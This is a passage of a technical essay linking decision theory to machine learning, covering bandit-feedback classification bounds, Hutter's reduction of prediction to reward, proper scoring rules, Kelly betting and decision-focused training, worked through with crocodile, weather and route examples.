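A program that labels photographs has a shorter task than a robot that must reach its dock. It receives a photograph, outputs a label and gets a score, and the next photograph doesn't depend on that label. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory of such decisions in the 1940s. Under this theory, supervised learning, the fourth item on Towell's list, becomes utility maximisation with little more than a change of sign.

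### From losses to risks

In Wald's theory, the world is in some unknown state. Someone makes an observation whose probability depends on that state and then chooses an act. A loss function gives a number for each pair of state and act. A decision rule assigns an act to each possible observation, and its risk in a given state is its average loss when the world is in that state.

Suppose a warden sees a dark shape in a river, either a crocodile or a log, and has to decide whether to close the water to swimmers. Through binoculars, 80 per cent of crocodiles and 30 per cent of logs look ridged, and the rest look smooth. Leaving the water open when the shape is a crocodile has a loss of 10, closing it when the shape is a log has a loss of 1, and right decisions have a loss of 0. The warden has four possible rules.

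| Rule | Risk if crocodile | Risk if log |
|---|---|---|
| Always close | 0 | 1 |
| Close if ridged | 2 | 0.3 |
| Close if smooth | 8 | 0.7 |
| Never close | 10 | 0 |

For example, the 2 in the second row comes from the 20 per cent of crocodiles that look smooth, each of which incurs a loss of 10.

Closing for smooth shapes is a bad rule, because closing for ridged ones has a lower risk in both columns. None of the other three rules has a lower risk than another in both columns, so the warden needs the probability that a shape is a crocodile to rank them by expected utility. If one shape in ten is a crocodile, closing for ridged shapes has an average risk of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47, against 0.9 for always closing and 1 for never closing. Always closing is best if half the shapes are crocodiles, and never closing is best if one in a hundred is.

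So each of the three sensible rules is the best one for some probability of a crocodile. Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. Under certain conditions, a rule minimises the average risk for some assignment of probabilities to the states if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities the warden should use. Wald took losses as given and showed that someone who follows a sensible rule acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the states, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities.

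In supervised learning, the unknown state is the whole distribution from which the inputs and their labels come. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, state the goal in the usual way. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk of a classifier h is its chance of being wrong:

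L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

The learner has a set H of candidate classifiers. It must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose risk is within ε of the lowest risk in H.

The learner can't calculate these risks because it doesn't know the distribution. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the examples it has. Suppose the warden's logbook describes 100 past shapes. Ten were crocodiles, of which 7 looked ridged, and 90 were logs, of which 30 looked ridged. Closing for ridged shapes would have given a total loss of 3 × 10 for the missed crocodiles plus 30 for the ridged logs, an average of 0.60. The averages for the other rules are 0.90 for always closing, 1.00 for never closing and 1.30 for closing if smooth. Empirical risk minimisation therefore picks the right rule, although 0.60 is a poor estimate of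 its true risk of 0.47.

More examples make the estimates more reliable. The number needed grows as log(|H|/δ)/ε², where |H| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, by a standard bound, about 15,300 labelled examples are enough to get within 5 percentage points of the best candidate (ε = 0.05) with 99 per cent probability (δ = 0.01).

### What a reward leaves out

One can also describe classification as reinforcement learning with a single step. The input, such as a photograph, is the situation, the label is the act, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for any other. A classifier's expected reward is 1 minus its risk, so the two problems are exactly equivalent and have the same best classifier.

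But it changes what the learner finds out. The warden's logbook records what each shape was, so the warden can work out how well all four rules would have done, including rules that nobody followed. This is full feedback, which shows how every possible output would have scored. A reward is bandit feedback, which shows only the score of the output given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't see what the others would have paid.

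The difference is large when there are many possible labels. Suppose a photograph belongs to one of 1,000 equally likely classes. Its label carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A learner that guesses at random and receives only a reward is right once in 1,000 tries. A right guess gives it the full 10 bits, but a wrong guess rules out just one class, which is worth 0.0014 bits. The average is

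0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

The label is therefore worth about 870 times as much as the reward for a random guess.

The ratio falls as the learner improves. Once it has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely classes, the reward for guessing one of them provides one bit of information, as much as the label would. If there were only two classes from the start, the reward always reveals the label, since a shape that isn't a crocodile must be a log.

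In some tasks nobody can supply the label. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, give the example of an advertiser who picks an advertisement for each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicked. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, imagine an epidemic in which each patient responds to exactly one of many drugs. Trying a drug on a patient shows whether that drug works, but if it fails, the trial doesn't show which one would have worked. They also point out that bandit feedback can be easier to collect, because a person can answer "Is this a horse?" much faster than they can find the right category in a long list.

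### The price of withholding the label

In 2008, Kakade and colleagues published the Banditron, a method for classification with bandit feedback. As *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) explains, it adapts the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, to this kind of feedback. Much of the theoretical work has aimed to measure how many times more mistakes a learner makes, or how many times more examples it needs, when labels are missing.

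A simple elimination method shows where the disadvantage comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and a million candidate classifiers, one of which is always right. For each photograph, the learner gives the label that the remaining candidates predict most often.

- If the learner sees the correct label after a mistake, it can discard every candidate that voted for anything else. The correct label cannot have had more than half the votes, or the learner would have chosen it, so each mistake eliminates at least half the candidates. The learner makes at most 19 mistakes.
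- If the learner hears only "wrong", it can discard only the candidates that voted for its answer. With 1,000 labels, that may be as few as one candidate in 1,000. The guarantee rises to about 13,800 mistakes.

Daniely and Halbertal proved bounds on how much worse a learner does with bandit feedback than with full feedback. The bounds hold for every set of candidates, including infinite ones. If some candidate is always right, a learner with bandit feedback need make at most 8k ln k times as many mistakes, where k is the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, this is about 55,000 times as many. They also found a case where the ratio is at least (k − 1)/2, or about 500 for 1,000 labels. The candidates in this case include every possible way to label a fixed collection of photographs, so there are no patterns to exploit. A learner with full feedback makes at most one mistake on each photograph.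 With bandit feedback, it has to try labels one by one, and on average it tries about half of the wrong ones before it finds the right one. Auer and Long had already found an upper bound of order k log k in 1999 for learners that don't randomise. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) describes their result and proves the analogous one for learners that do.

If no candidate is always right, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best candidate. Daniely and Halbertal found that telling the learner only whether each prediction was right, instead of showing it the correct label, multiplies regret by at most order √k, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 labels, √k is about 32.

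Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, showed that it can be much lower. After T photographs with K labels, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

min(|H| + √T, √(KT log|H|))

again apart from logarithmic factors. Take a million photographs and 1,000 labels, and ignore constants and logarithms. With 1,000 candidates, the first expression gives 2,000 and the second about 32,000, so the smaller applies. The part that grows with T is √T, the same as with full feedback. With a million candidates, the first expression exceeds the number of photographs and guarantees nothing, so the learner pays the full price of √K.

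This saving is possible because Erez and colleagues use the fact that each photograph has only one correct label. In a general problem with 1,000 acts, any number of acts might earn a high reward on a given occasion, and a method has to allow for that. Describing classification as just another reward problem therefore discards both the labels and the knowledge that only one answer earns a reward.

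The disadvantage of bandit feedback changes again if only the final classifier counts, not mistakes during training. If some candidate is always right, the number of examples needed with full feedback grows as 1/ε, and bandit feedback can require K times as many. If no candidate is perfect, even a learner with labels needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to tell the best candidate from others that are nearly as good. Erez and colleagues proved in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* that in this second case, bandit feedback requires only a constant factor more examples when ε is small enough.

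Their algorithm starts by guessing at random and keeps the photographs that it labelled correctly. It uses these to work out how often to consult each candidate. In the second phase, half of its answers come from candidates chosen with those frequencies and half are random. Each correct answer counts in inverse proportion to the chance of giving it, so an answer with a 1 in 100 chance counts 100 times. This corrects for the answers that the algorithm didn't try. At the end, it picks the candidate that agrees with the largest weighted total of correct answers.

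The second phase takes on the order of K/ε + 1/ε² trials, times a logarithm. With K = 1,000 labels and ε = 0.05, the first term is 20,000 and the second is 400. With ε = 0.0001, they are 10 million and 100 million, so the extra trials needed because of bandit feedback are now the smaller part. However, the guarantee for the whole algorithm also includes a term of order K⁹. For 1,000 labels this is 10²⁷, and 1/ε² is larger only if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so nobody with 1,000 labels will get near the limit the theorem describes. At ordinary accuracies, plain random guessing has a better guarantee, on the order of K/ε² trials.

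For the case where some candidate is perfect, Hanneke and colleagues found in 2026 how the added difficulty of bandit feedback depends on the set of candidates, up to logarithmic factors. With full feedback, the difficulty depends on how many photographs the candidates can disagree about in a certain structured way. With bandit feedback, it depends on the total number of rival labels for those photographs. Five photographs with one rival label each count as 5 with either kind of feedback. If each has 999 rivals, they still count as 5 with full feedback but as 4,995 with bandit feedback. The added difficulty therefore depends on how many labels remain plausible for a given photograph, which may be far fewer than the labels on the list.

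Their method, ListCascade, takes advantage of this. It starts by guessing at random among 1,000 labels, which produces one labelled photograph in about 1,000 tries. It uses the first labelled photographs to learn an easier task, narrowing the possible labels for any photograph to about 500. It then guesses only within these shorter lists, so about one guess in 500 is right, and it learns lists of about 250. After about ten rounds, each list contains one label.

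A learnable task remains learnable when labels are withheld, provided the number of possible labels is finite. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) extends this to photographs with several correct labels, where a learner can learn from bandit feedback any set of classifiers it could learn from the complete lists of correct labels.

### The reward maximiser as a predictor

Hutter argues that all tasks requiring intelligence are utility maximisation, and as part of that argument he reduces sequence prediction to reward maximisation. An agent predicts a string of bits one at a time and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. The reward is its only input.

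Suppose first that the agent knows the probabilities. For instance, each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and the last bit was 1. The agent's prediction doesn't affect the bits or what the agent will know about them, because it can infer the bit from the reward whichever prediction it makes. The bit was 0 if the agent predicted 1 and got no reward, or predicted 0 and got a reward. Expected future reward is therefore the same for both predictions, so the agent predicts 1, which is more likely to be right now.

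In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter proves that, for any known distribution over strings of bits, the reward maximiser always predicts the more probable bit, as the best possible predictor does, no matter how many steps ahead it plans. Over m bits, its expected total reward is m minus the expected number of errors.

The agent has no reason to explore, because every prediction is equally informative. Hutter contrasts this with a search for the lowest value of an unknown function. Suppose the function has two possible inputs, and each has an output of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The second has an expected output of 2.5, so an agent that cares only about the next output will never try it. But the second input might give 1, and the agent could then use it for every remaining try. If the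 agent has more than three tries left, trying the second input lowers the expected total of the remaining outputs. With four left, staying with the first input gives a total of 8, while trying the second once and then using the better of the two gives 2.5 + 3 × 1.75 = 7.75 on average.

Hutter's proof works only for two symbols. With three or more, the agent can't be sure which symbol occurred after a wrong prediction, and what it learns can depend on what it predicted. The reduction still works if the agent also observes each symbol, which amounts to restoring the labels.

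When the agent doesn't know the probabilities, the standard for comparison is a predictor devised by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It considers every program that could be printing the string and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that short programs count for more. It then predicts the bit that has the greater total weight among the remaining programs. Each error rules out the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the true string. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K), because that program is never ruled out. The weight can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K errors.

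Solomonoff's method also works on random strings, where even a predictor that uses the true probabilities makes errors. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), if such a predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E. As E grows from 10,000 to a million, √E grows only from 100 to 1,000.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses the same weights for a different kind of program, one that takes the agent's outputs and returns rewards. The halving argument fails here because the programs that reward predicting 0 and those that reward predicting 1 may not hold all the weight between them. Under some programs, neither prediction earns a reward. Suppose the two groups hold 2 per cent and 1 per cent of the remaining weight. The agent predicts 0, and if it is wrong, that may eliminate only 2 per cent of the weight.

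Hutter could prove only that each error removes a weight of at least about 2^(−K). The program for the true string gave the correct prediction at least that much weight, and the wrong prediction the agent chose had at least as much weight as the correct one. The agent therefore makes at most on the order of 2^K errors. For K = 20, the bound rises from about 20 errors to about a million.

This arises because Solomonoff's predictor has the task built in, whereas AIXI has to learn from its rewards that they depend on matching a hidden string. Unlike in the previous results, bandit feedback isn't the cause, because with two symbols the reward reveals the right answer. The proof covers only strings that a deterministic program can print, and only an agent that looks one step ahead.

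The bound may be much worse than the agent's real performance. Hutter couldn't construct a string on which the agent makes more than order K errors, and he conjectured that a bound of order K exists, though he had "only weak arguments" for it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he still listed the question as open and called the proved bound "too weak to be of practical importance". No one appears to have improved the bound since. Every prediction problem has therefore been proved to be a reward problem for an agent that knows the probabilities, but it is still a conjecture that a general reward maximiser learns to predict as well as a dedicated predictor.

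### Why examples teach faster than rewards

Hutter's description of supervised learning differs from the single-step one. AIXI still receives a reward for each correct answer, but its other input now contains examples, such as a picture of a tree with the word "tree". Sometimes the environment presents a picture with a question mark in place of the word.

Hutter argues that the agent then has to learn two things. The first is the relation between pictures and words, which may take a long program to describe. The agent can learn this from the examples alone, because AIXI favours short programs that account for everything it observes, and any short description of many examples has to include the relation. The second is to use this relation to fill in the question marks. The agent can learn this only from the rewards, but the rule is simple, so a few bits of reward are enough.

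An agent that sees only pictures and rewards has to get the whole relation out of the rewards. Suppose the relation takes 10,000 bits to describe and there are 1,000 equally common words. At 10 bits per example, about 1,000 examples could convey it. Rewards of 0 or 1 carry at most one bit each, so the agent needs at least 10,000 of them. At the rate of 0.011 bits for a random guess, it would need nearly 900,000. (Both rates are idealised. The examples carry less as their labels become predictable, and the rewards carry more as the guesses improve.)

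The limit of one bit per reward follows from counting and holds for any learner. Hutter expects AIXI to encode the relation this way and reuse it for the questions, but he presents the rest of the argument as motivation and doesn't prove it. For an agent that knows the true probabilities, optimal behaviour follows from the definition.

This reduction makes supervised learning a case of reward maximisation by keeping the labels among the agent's observations. For object recognition, Silver and colleagues instead reward the agent for each object it names correctly. The best policy is the same, but a learner that receives only those rewards has a much harder task.

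### Training loss and loss on new data

A supervised learner doesn't maximise the expected utility that defines its task, even with full feedback. That utility is minus the risk, where the risk is the average loss over all inputs the distribution might produce. The learner can only lower its loss on the examples it has, which can differ widely from the risk.

Luck is one reason. Suppose a million candidates label photographs as "crocodile" or "log" by tossing a coin, and the learner picks the one that does best on 20 training photographs. The chance that at least one candidate gets all 20 right is about 61 per cent. That candidate has zero training loss but will mislabel about half of new photographs. The best training score tends to rise by luck as the learner considers more candidates, which is why the number of examples in the standard bound grows with the number of candidates.

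The other reason is that the training loss often doesn't single out one classifier. For example, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible images with 20 pixels that are each black or white. The correct labels of 1,000 of them don't determine the label of any of the other 1,047,576. If the learner considers every possible classifier, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 of them have zero training loss, and for any image outside the training set, exactly half of these label it "crocodile" and half "log". The quantity that the learner maximises is the same for all of them. The standard bound reflects this, since it requires about 580 million examples, over 500 times as many as there are images.

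The learner's success on new images must therefore depend partly on something other than the training loss. Engineers may restrict the candidates, for example to classifiers that add up a weight for each black pixel and compare the total with a threshold. They may also change the objective to penalise complicated classifiers. A large neural network can often reach nearly the same training loss with many different settings of its parameters, so the result also depends on the starting values and the path that gradient descent takes from there. The objective is nearly the same for all these settings, so it alone can't explain why training ends at one and not another.

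Engineers estimate the risk by testing the network on labelled photographs held back from training. Often the training loss keeps falling while the loss on these photographs starts to rise. Many engineers then stop training or go back to an earlier version of the network. They choose a network that does worse on the training objective because they expect it to do better on new photographs.

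## Probability forecasts and the scores that judge them

The neural network in the crocodile example outputs a probability, and so does a weather service. Such a forecaster chooses a distribution to report, with one probability for every possible outcome. Someone then scores the report against what happened. A forecaster who maximises the expected score will report honestly under some scoring rules and exaggerate under others.

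### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster reports the distribution P and receives the reward S(P, x) when x happens. If the forecaster believes Q, the expected reward is the average of S(P, x) over all outcomes x, weighted by Q. Write S(P, Q) for this average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a score as proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q)

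for all P and Q, and as strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper score, the honest report is the only best one. They add that Bayesian statisticians often simply call scores utilities.

Suppose the true chance of rain one morning is 70 per cent, and the forecaster knows this. The table shows the average scores of three possible forecasts under log loss, the Brier score and the linear score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and dry weather as 0. The linear score is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

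| Report of rain | Log loss (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, so when an event has a 70 per cent chance, the best report under both is 70 per cent. Exaggerating to 90 per cent raises the average log loss by the KL divergence, 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. The linear score isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. The best report under it is 100 per cent.

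Suppose that the forecaster can only say "rain" or "dry" and gets a reward of 1 for being right. Always saying "rain" is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing in proportion to the odds, by saying "rain" at random 70 per cent of the time, is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. These are the figures in the last column. Someone who says "rain" with probability q is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is also the average linear score of the forecast q. This is a straight line in q, so the maximum is at one end. Both log loss, the usual objective for training language models on text, and the reward for correct guesses give the forecaster an expected quantity to maximise, but the best forecast under log loss is the true distribution, while the reward is highest for always guessing the most likely outcome.

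The forecaster could also report a probability and receive a reward of 1 if the outcome given the higher probability happens. Every report above 50 per cent then earns 0.7 on average. This score is proper, because no report does better on average than the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper, because a report of 51 per cent does as well as an honest report of 70 per cent.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play", in 1950. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Their result has a simple picture. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance of rain is p. For the logarithmic score, which is minus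 the log loss, this is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), a U-shaped curve. The expected score for reporting q when the true chance is p is

G(q) + G′(q)(p − q)

which is the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at q. A U-shaped curve lies above all such lines, so the honest report wins, and the gap between the curve and the line is the cost of misreporting. The line that touches the curve at 0.9 has a height of −0.765 at 0.7, where the curve itself is at −0.611. The gap is again 0.154. Any other strictly convex curve produces a strictly proper score in the same way, so there are infinitely many of them.

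These scores all rank the same forecast best, but they can rank the others differently. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 10 per cent, and that one forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 25 per cent. The first has the lower excess Brier score (0.008 against 0.023), but the second has the lower excess log loss (0.072 against 0.144). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many forecasts, and they see no alternative to choosing the score with the application in mind.

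Whether a forecaster reports honestly also depends on what they want. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and a forecaster who knows this can win a prize by outscoring a rival who reports 70 per cent. An honest report can only tie, but a report of 90 per cent scores better whenever it rains, and so wins 70 per cent of the time. The forecaster therefore has a reason to misreport even though the score is strictly proper, because their utility depends on winning the prize, not on the score itself.

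*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such rules. For a human forecaster, strict propriety means a penalty for misreporting a belief. A trained model has no belief to misreport, so strict propriety means instead that its expected score is best if and only if its distribution matches that of the data. This second meaning, unlike the first, doesn't require anyone to want a good score.

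### Betting on the forecast

The log score has a literal interpretation in money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who bets on a long series of events and can reinvest the winnings. Suppose that each morning the gambler splits everything between "rain" and "dry" at even odds, so that the stake on the right outcome doubles and the other stake is lost. With a 70–30 split, rain multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 and dry weather multiplies it by 0.6. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

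0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082

per morning. With a 90–10 split it shrinks by 0.071. After 100 mornings, 70 of them rainy, the first gambler has turned £1 into about £3,700 and the second has less than a tenth of a penny. The difference in growth is 0.154 per morning, the same KL divergence as before. It has to be, because the log of the multiplier is just the log score plus a constant, ln 2.

A gambler who cares about expected money should instead put everything on rain. That multiplies expected wealth by 1.4 every morning, against 1.16 for the 70–30 split. After ten mornings the expected wealth from £1 is about £29, but the gambler has a 2.8 per cent chance of having £1,024 and a 97.2 per cent chance of having nothing. Expected money corresponds to the linear score, which is also maximised by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome.

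Lecture notes from UCLA describe Kelly's rule as the best one for an investor with a logarithmic utility function, but Kelly denied that the reason for the logarithm had anything to do with how the gambler values money. The logarithm matters because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies. With probability one, Kelly's gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who always bets a different fixed share, and stays ahead. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich. He also described a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest the winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on whichever event has the highest expected return. The same beliefs can therefore lead to different bets, and one can explain Kelly's rule either by an unusual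 taste for money or by an ordinary one in a very long game.

If the bookmaker takes no cut, the best way to split the money is in proportion to the gambler's own probabilities, whatever the odds, though the odds do affect the profit. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) writes the expected growth as the KL divergence of the market's forecast from the truth, minus that of the gambler's forecast. Suppose the odds imply a 60 per cent chance of rain, the true chance is 70 per cent and the gambler believes 90 per cent. The growth is 0.022 − 0.154 = −0.132. The gambler is right that the market underrates rain, but goes broke over repeated bets because the gambler's forecast is further from the truth than the market's.

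Grady and colleagues made this into a test for language models, which had to build forecasting programs and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The reward after each day of matches was the change in the logarithm of wealth. In their April 2026 results, all the models lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 per cent, so a model could forecast slightly better than the market and still lose.

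Two forecasting methods can give the same yes-or-no answers but earn different amounts when used for betting. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, studied ways to combine two probabilities for the same yes-or-no question. If the reports are 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55, while multiplying the odds gives 0.63. Both count as "yes" at a 50 per cent threshold. But in a simulation where the reports came from independent evidence, so that multiplying the odds was correct, a gambler who averaged had about 1/478 of the wealth of one who multiplied the odds after 100 rounds, a gap of 0.089 bits per round. In another simulation, where the question had two readings and only one was intended, averaging was correct and multiplying the odds lost money.

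Forecasters can also bet against one another. Suppose two weather models put the chance of rain at 70 and 90 per cent, and £50 is staked on behalf of each, split between rain and dry in line with its forecast. The winning bets share the £100 pool in proportion to their size. If it rains, the first model ends up with £43.75 and the second with £56.25. A Bayesian who gave the two models equal credence beforehand would now give them 43.75 and 56.25 per cent. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses this correspondence to compare forecasts that change over time, such as the chance of winning during a match. The bankrolls change each time the forecasts are updated, so the comparison can begin before the final result. In Beuoy's simulations, this method was generally better than average log loss or the Brier score at telling a correct model from an incorrect one.

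### A score as many small decisions

Few people use forecasts to gamble. The walker from the first example loses 2 units of utility by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 8 by being caught in the rain without one. Divided by their total, these losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 is also the walker's threshold. For any simple precaution with threshold q, the user loses q by taking it unnecessarily and 1 − q by not taking it when it is needed, each multiplied by the total of the two losses.

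Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, found a general method that covers both proper scores and decisions of this kind. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the theorem behind it with an umbrella whose threshold is 40 per cent. Give each threshold q a weight m(q), which reflects how often such decisions come up and how much is at stake in them. When the forecast is x, users with thresholds below x take the precaution and the others don't, so the total losses are

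if it rains: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

if it stays dry: ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is log loss.

Exaggerating a 70 per cent forecast to 90 per cent raises the expected loss only for users with thresholds between the two figures, because only they act differently. Someone with a threshold of 80 per cent skips the precaution after an honest forecast, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, but takes it after the exaggerated one, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The extra loss is 0.10, and for any threshold q in this range it is q − 0.7. Adding up these extra losses gives 0.04 with the Brier weights and 0.154 with the logarithmic weights.

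This also explains why the better forecast for the walker had the worse log loss in the first example. When the true chance of rain was 30 per cent, the forecast of 15 per cent misled only people with thresholds between 15 and 30 per cent, including the walker. The forecast of 60 per cent misled everyone with a threshold between 30 and 60 per cent, which adds up to a larger loss under the logarithmic weights.

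Levinstein concludes that the right score depends on the decisions one expects to face. Someone wondering whether their house will burn down should care about the difference between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, because it affects how much insurance is worth buying. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million won't affect what they do, and log loss gives it too much weight. For rain, thresholds close to 50 per cent probably matter most.

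Conversely, any decision problem generates a proper score, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes. The user takes whichever act is best according to the forecast, and the forecaster's score is the user's loss. With a single user, the score isn't strictly proper, because the umbrella walker does the same thing after a forecast of 25 per cent as after one of 95 per cent. A strictly proper score must put some weight on every range of thresholds. In this sense, it is the expected utility of someone who doesn't yet know which decision they will have to make. Levinstein assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, which isn't true of a forecast of a bank run.

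### One forecast for many users

If a forecaster knows the true probabilities, all these users can share one forecast. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that each user can then choose the act with the lowest expected loss under their own loss function. But a learned forecast is never exactly right, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that the forecast will lead every user to a good act.

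Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues proposed a standard for such forecasts in *Omnipredictors* (2021). Take a collection of loss functions and a collection of rival rules that turn the available information directly into acts. A forecast is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the first collection,

expected loss of acting on the forecast ≤ expected loss of the best rival rule + ε

where ε is a small allowance. The forecaster trains once, and each user then applies their own loss without going back to the data.

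Suppose that half of all mornings are cloudy, with a 50 per cent chance of rain, and half are clear, with a 10 per cent chance. A forecast of 30 per cent every day is calibrated, meaning that it rains on 30 per cent of the days with that forecast. The walker, whose threshold is 20 per cent, therefore always carries the umbrella and gets a utility of 8. Carrying it only on cloudy mornings would give 8 on those mornings and 9 on clear ones, an average of 8.5. The constant forecast is therefore not an omnipredictor if that rule is among those it is compared with.

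Its errors follow a pattern that a rival rule can exploit, because it is 20 points too low whenever there are clouds and 20 points too high whenever there are none. Multiaccuracy roughly requires that errors have no such pattern. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes an earlier result that calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough to build omnipredictors for general classes of losses. A forecaster who says 50 per cent under clouds and 10 per cent otherwise satisfies both, and the walker gets 8.5. The guarantee compares the forecast only with the chosen rivals, so a user may still do much worse than with the true probabilities. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) names efficient learning as the main difficulty.

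An engineer who knows the user's decision in advance can aim for that alone. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, start from the common practice of first predicting some quantities, such as travel times, and then choosing the plan that is best if the predictions are right. They train the predictor on the loss from the resulting decision:

ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · w*(ĉ) − z*(c)

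Here c contains the true costs and ĉ the predicted ones, w*(ĉ) is the plan that looks best under the predictions, and z*(c) is the lowest cost any plan could have achieved.

A more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a van can go through town in 20 minutes or take the motorway, which takes 12, 14, 16 or 60 minutes depending on whether there are zero, one, two or three convoys of lorries. The four cases are equally common, and an engineer will only use a straight line to predict motorway times. The line with the lowest squared error predicts 3.6, 18.2, 32.8 and 47.4 minutes. If the van takes the road with the shorter predicted time, it goes through town when there are two convoys, which wastes 4 minutes. Another line predicts 10, 14, 18 and 22 minutes. Its total squared error is nearly three times as large (1,452 against 529), mostly because it is off by 38 minutes when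 there are three convoys, but a van following its predictions takes the faster road in all four cases.

The problem arises because a straight line cannot fit all four times. A model flexible enough to predict them all correctly would make no bad decisions. In experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise found that training on decisions could help a great deal, particularly when the model had the wrong form.

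This loss is harder to train on. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't tell which way to adjust the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimise a smoother substitute called SPO+, and they prove that under mild conditions it leads to the same result when there is enough data. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses SPO+ for the same reason. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis developed a way to train decision trees, which predict by applying a series of simple tests, on the decision loss in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2020).

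The decision-trained line is good only for the decision it was trained for. If roadworks raise the time through town to 40 minutes, the van will take the motorway when there are three convoys on it, because the line predicts 22 minutes, and the journey will take 60. Using the line with the lower squared error now leads to the faster road in all four cases. Whether to train for one decision or for many depends on how sure the engineer is that the decision won't change.

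### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Some philosophers apply the same mathematics to belief. In epistemic utility theory, the accuracy of a person's credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, serves as the utility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* places this approach among theories that judge beliefs by how well they promote something good, as consequentialists judge acts.

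James Joyce used this idea in 1998 to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.50 either way, so they are more accurate in both cases. More generally, Joyce's argument shows that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible case, while credences that already obey them can't be improved in this way.

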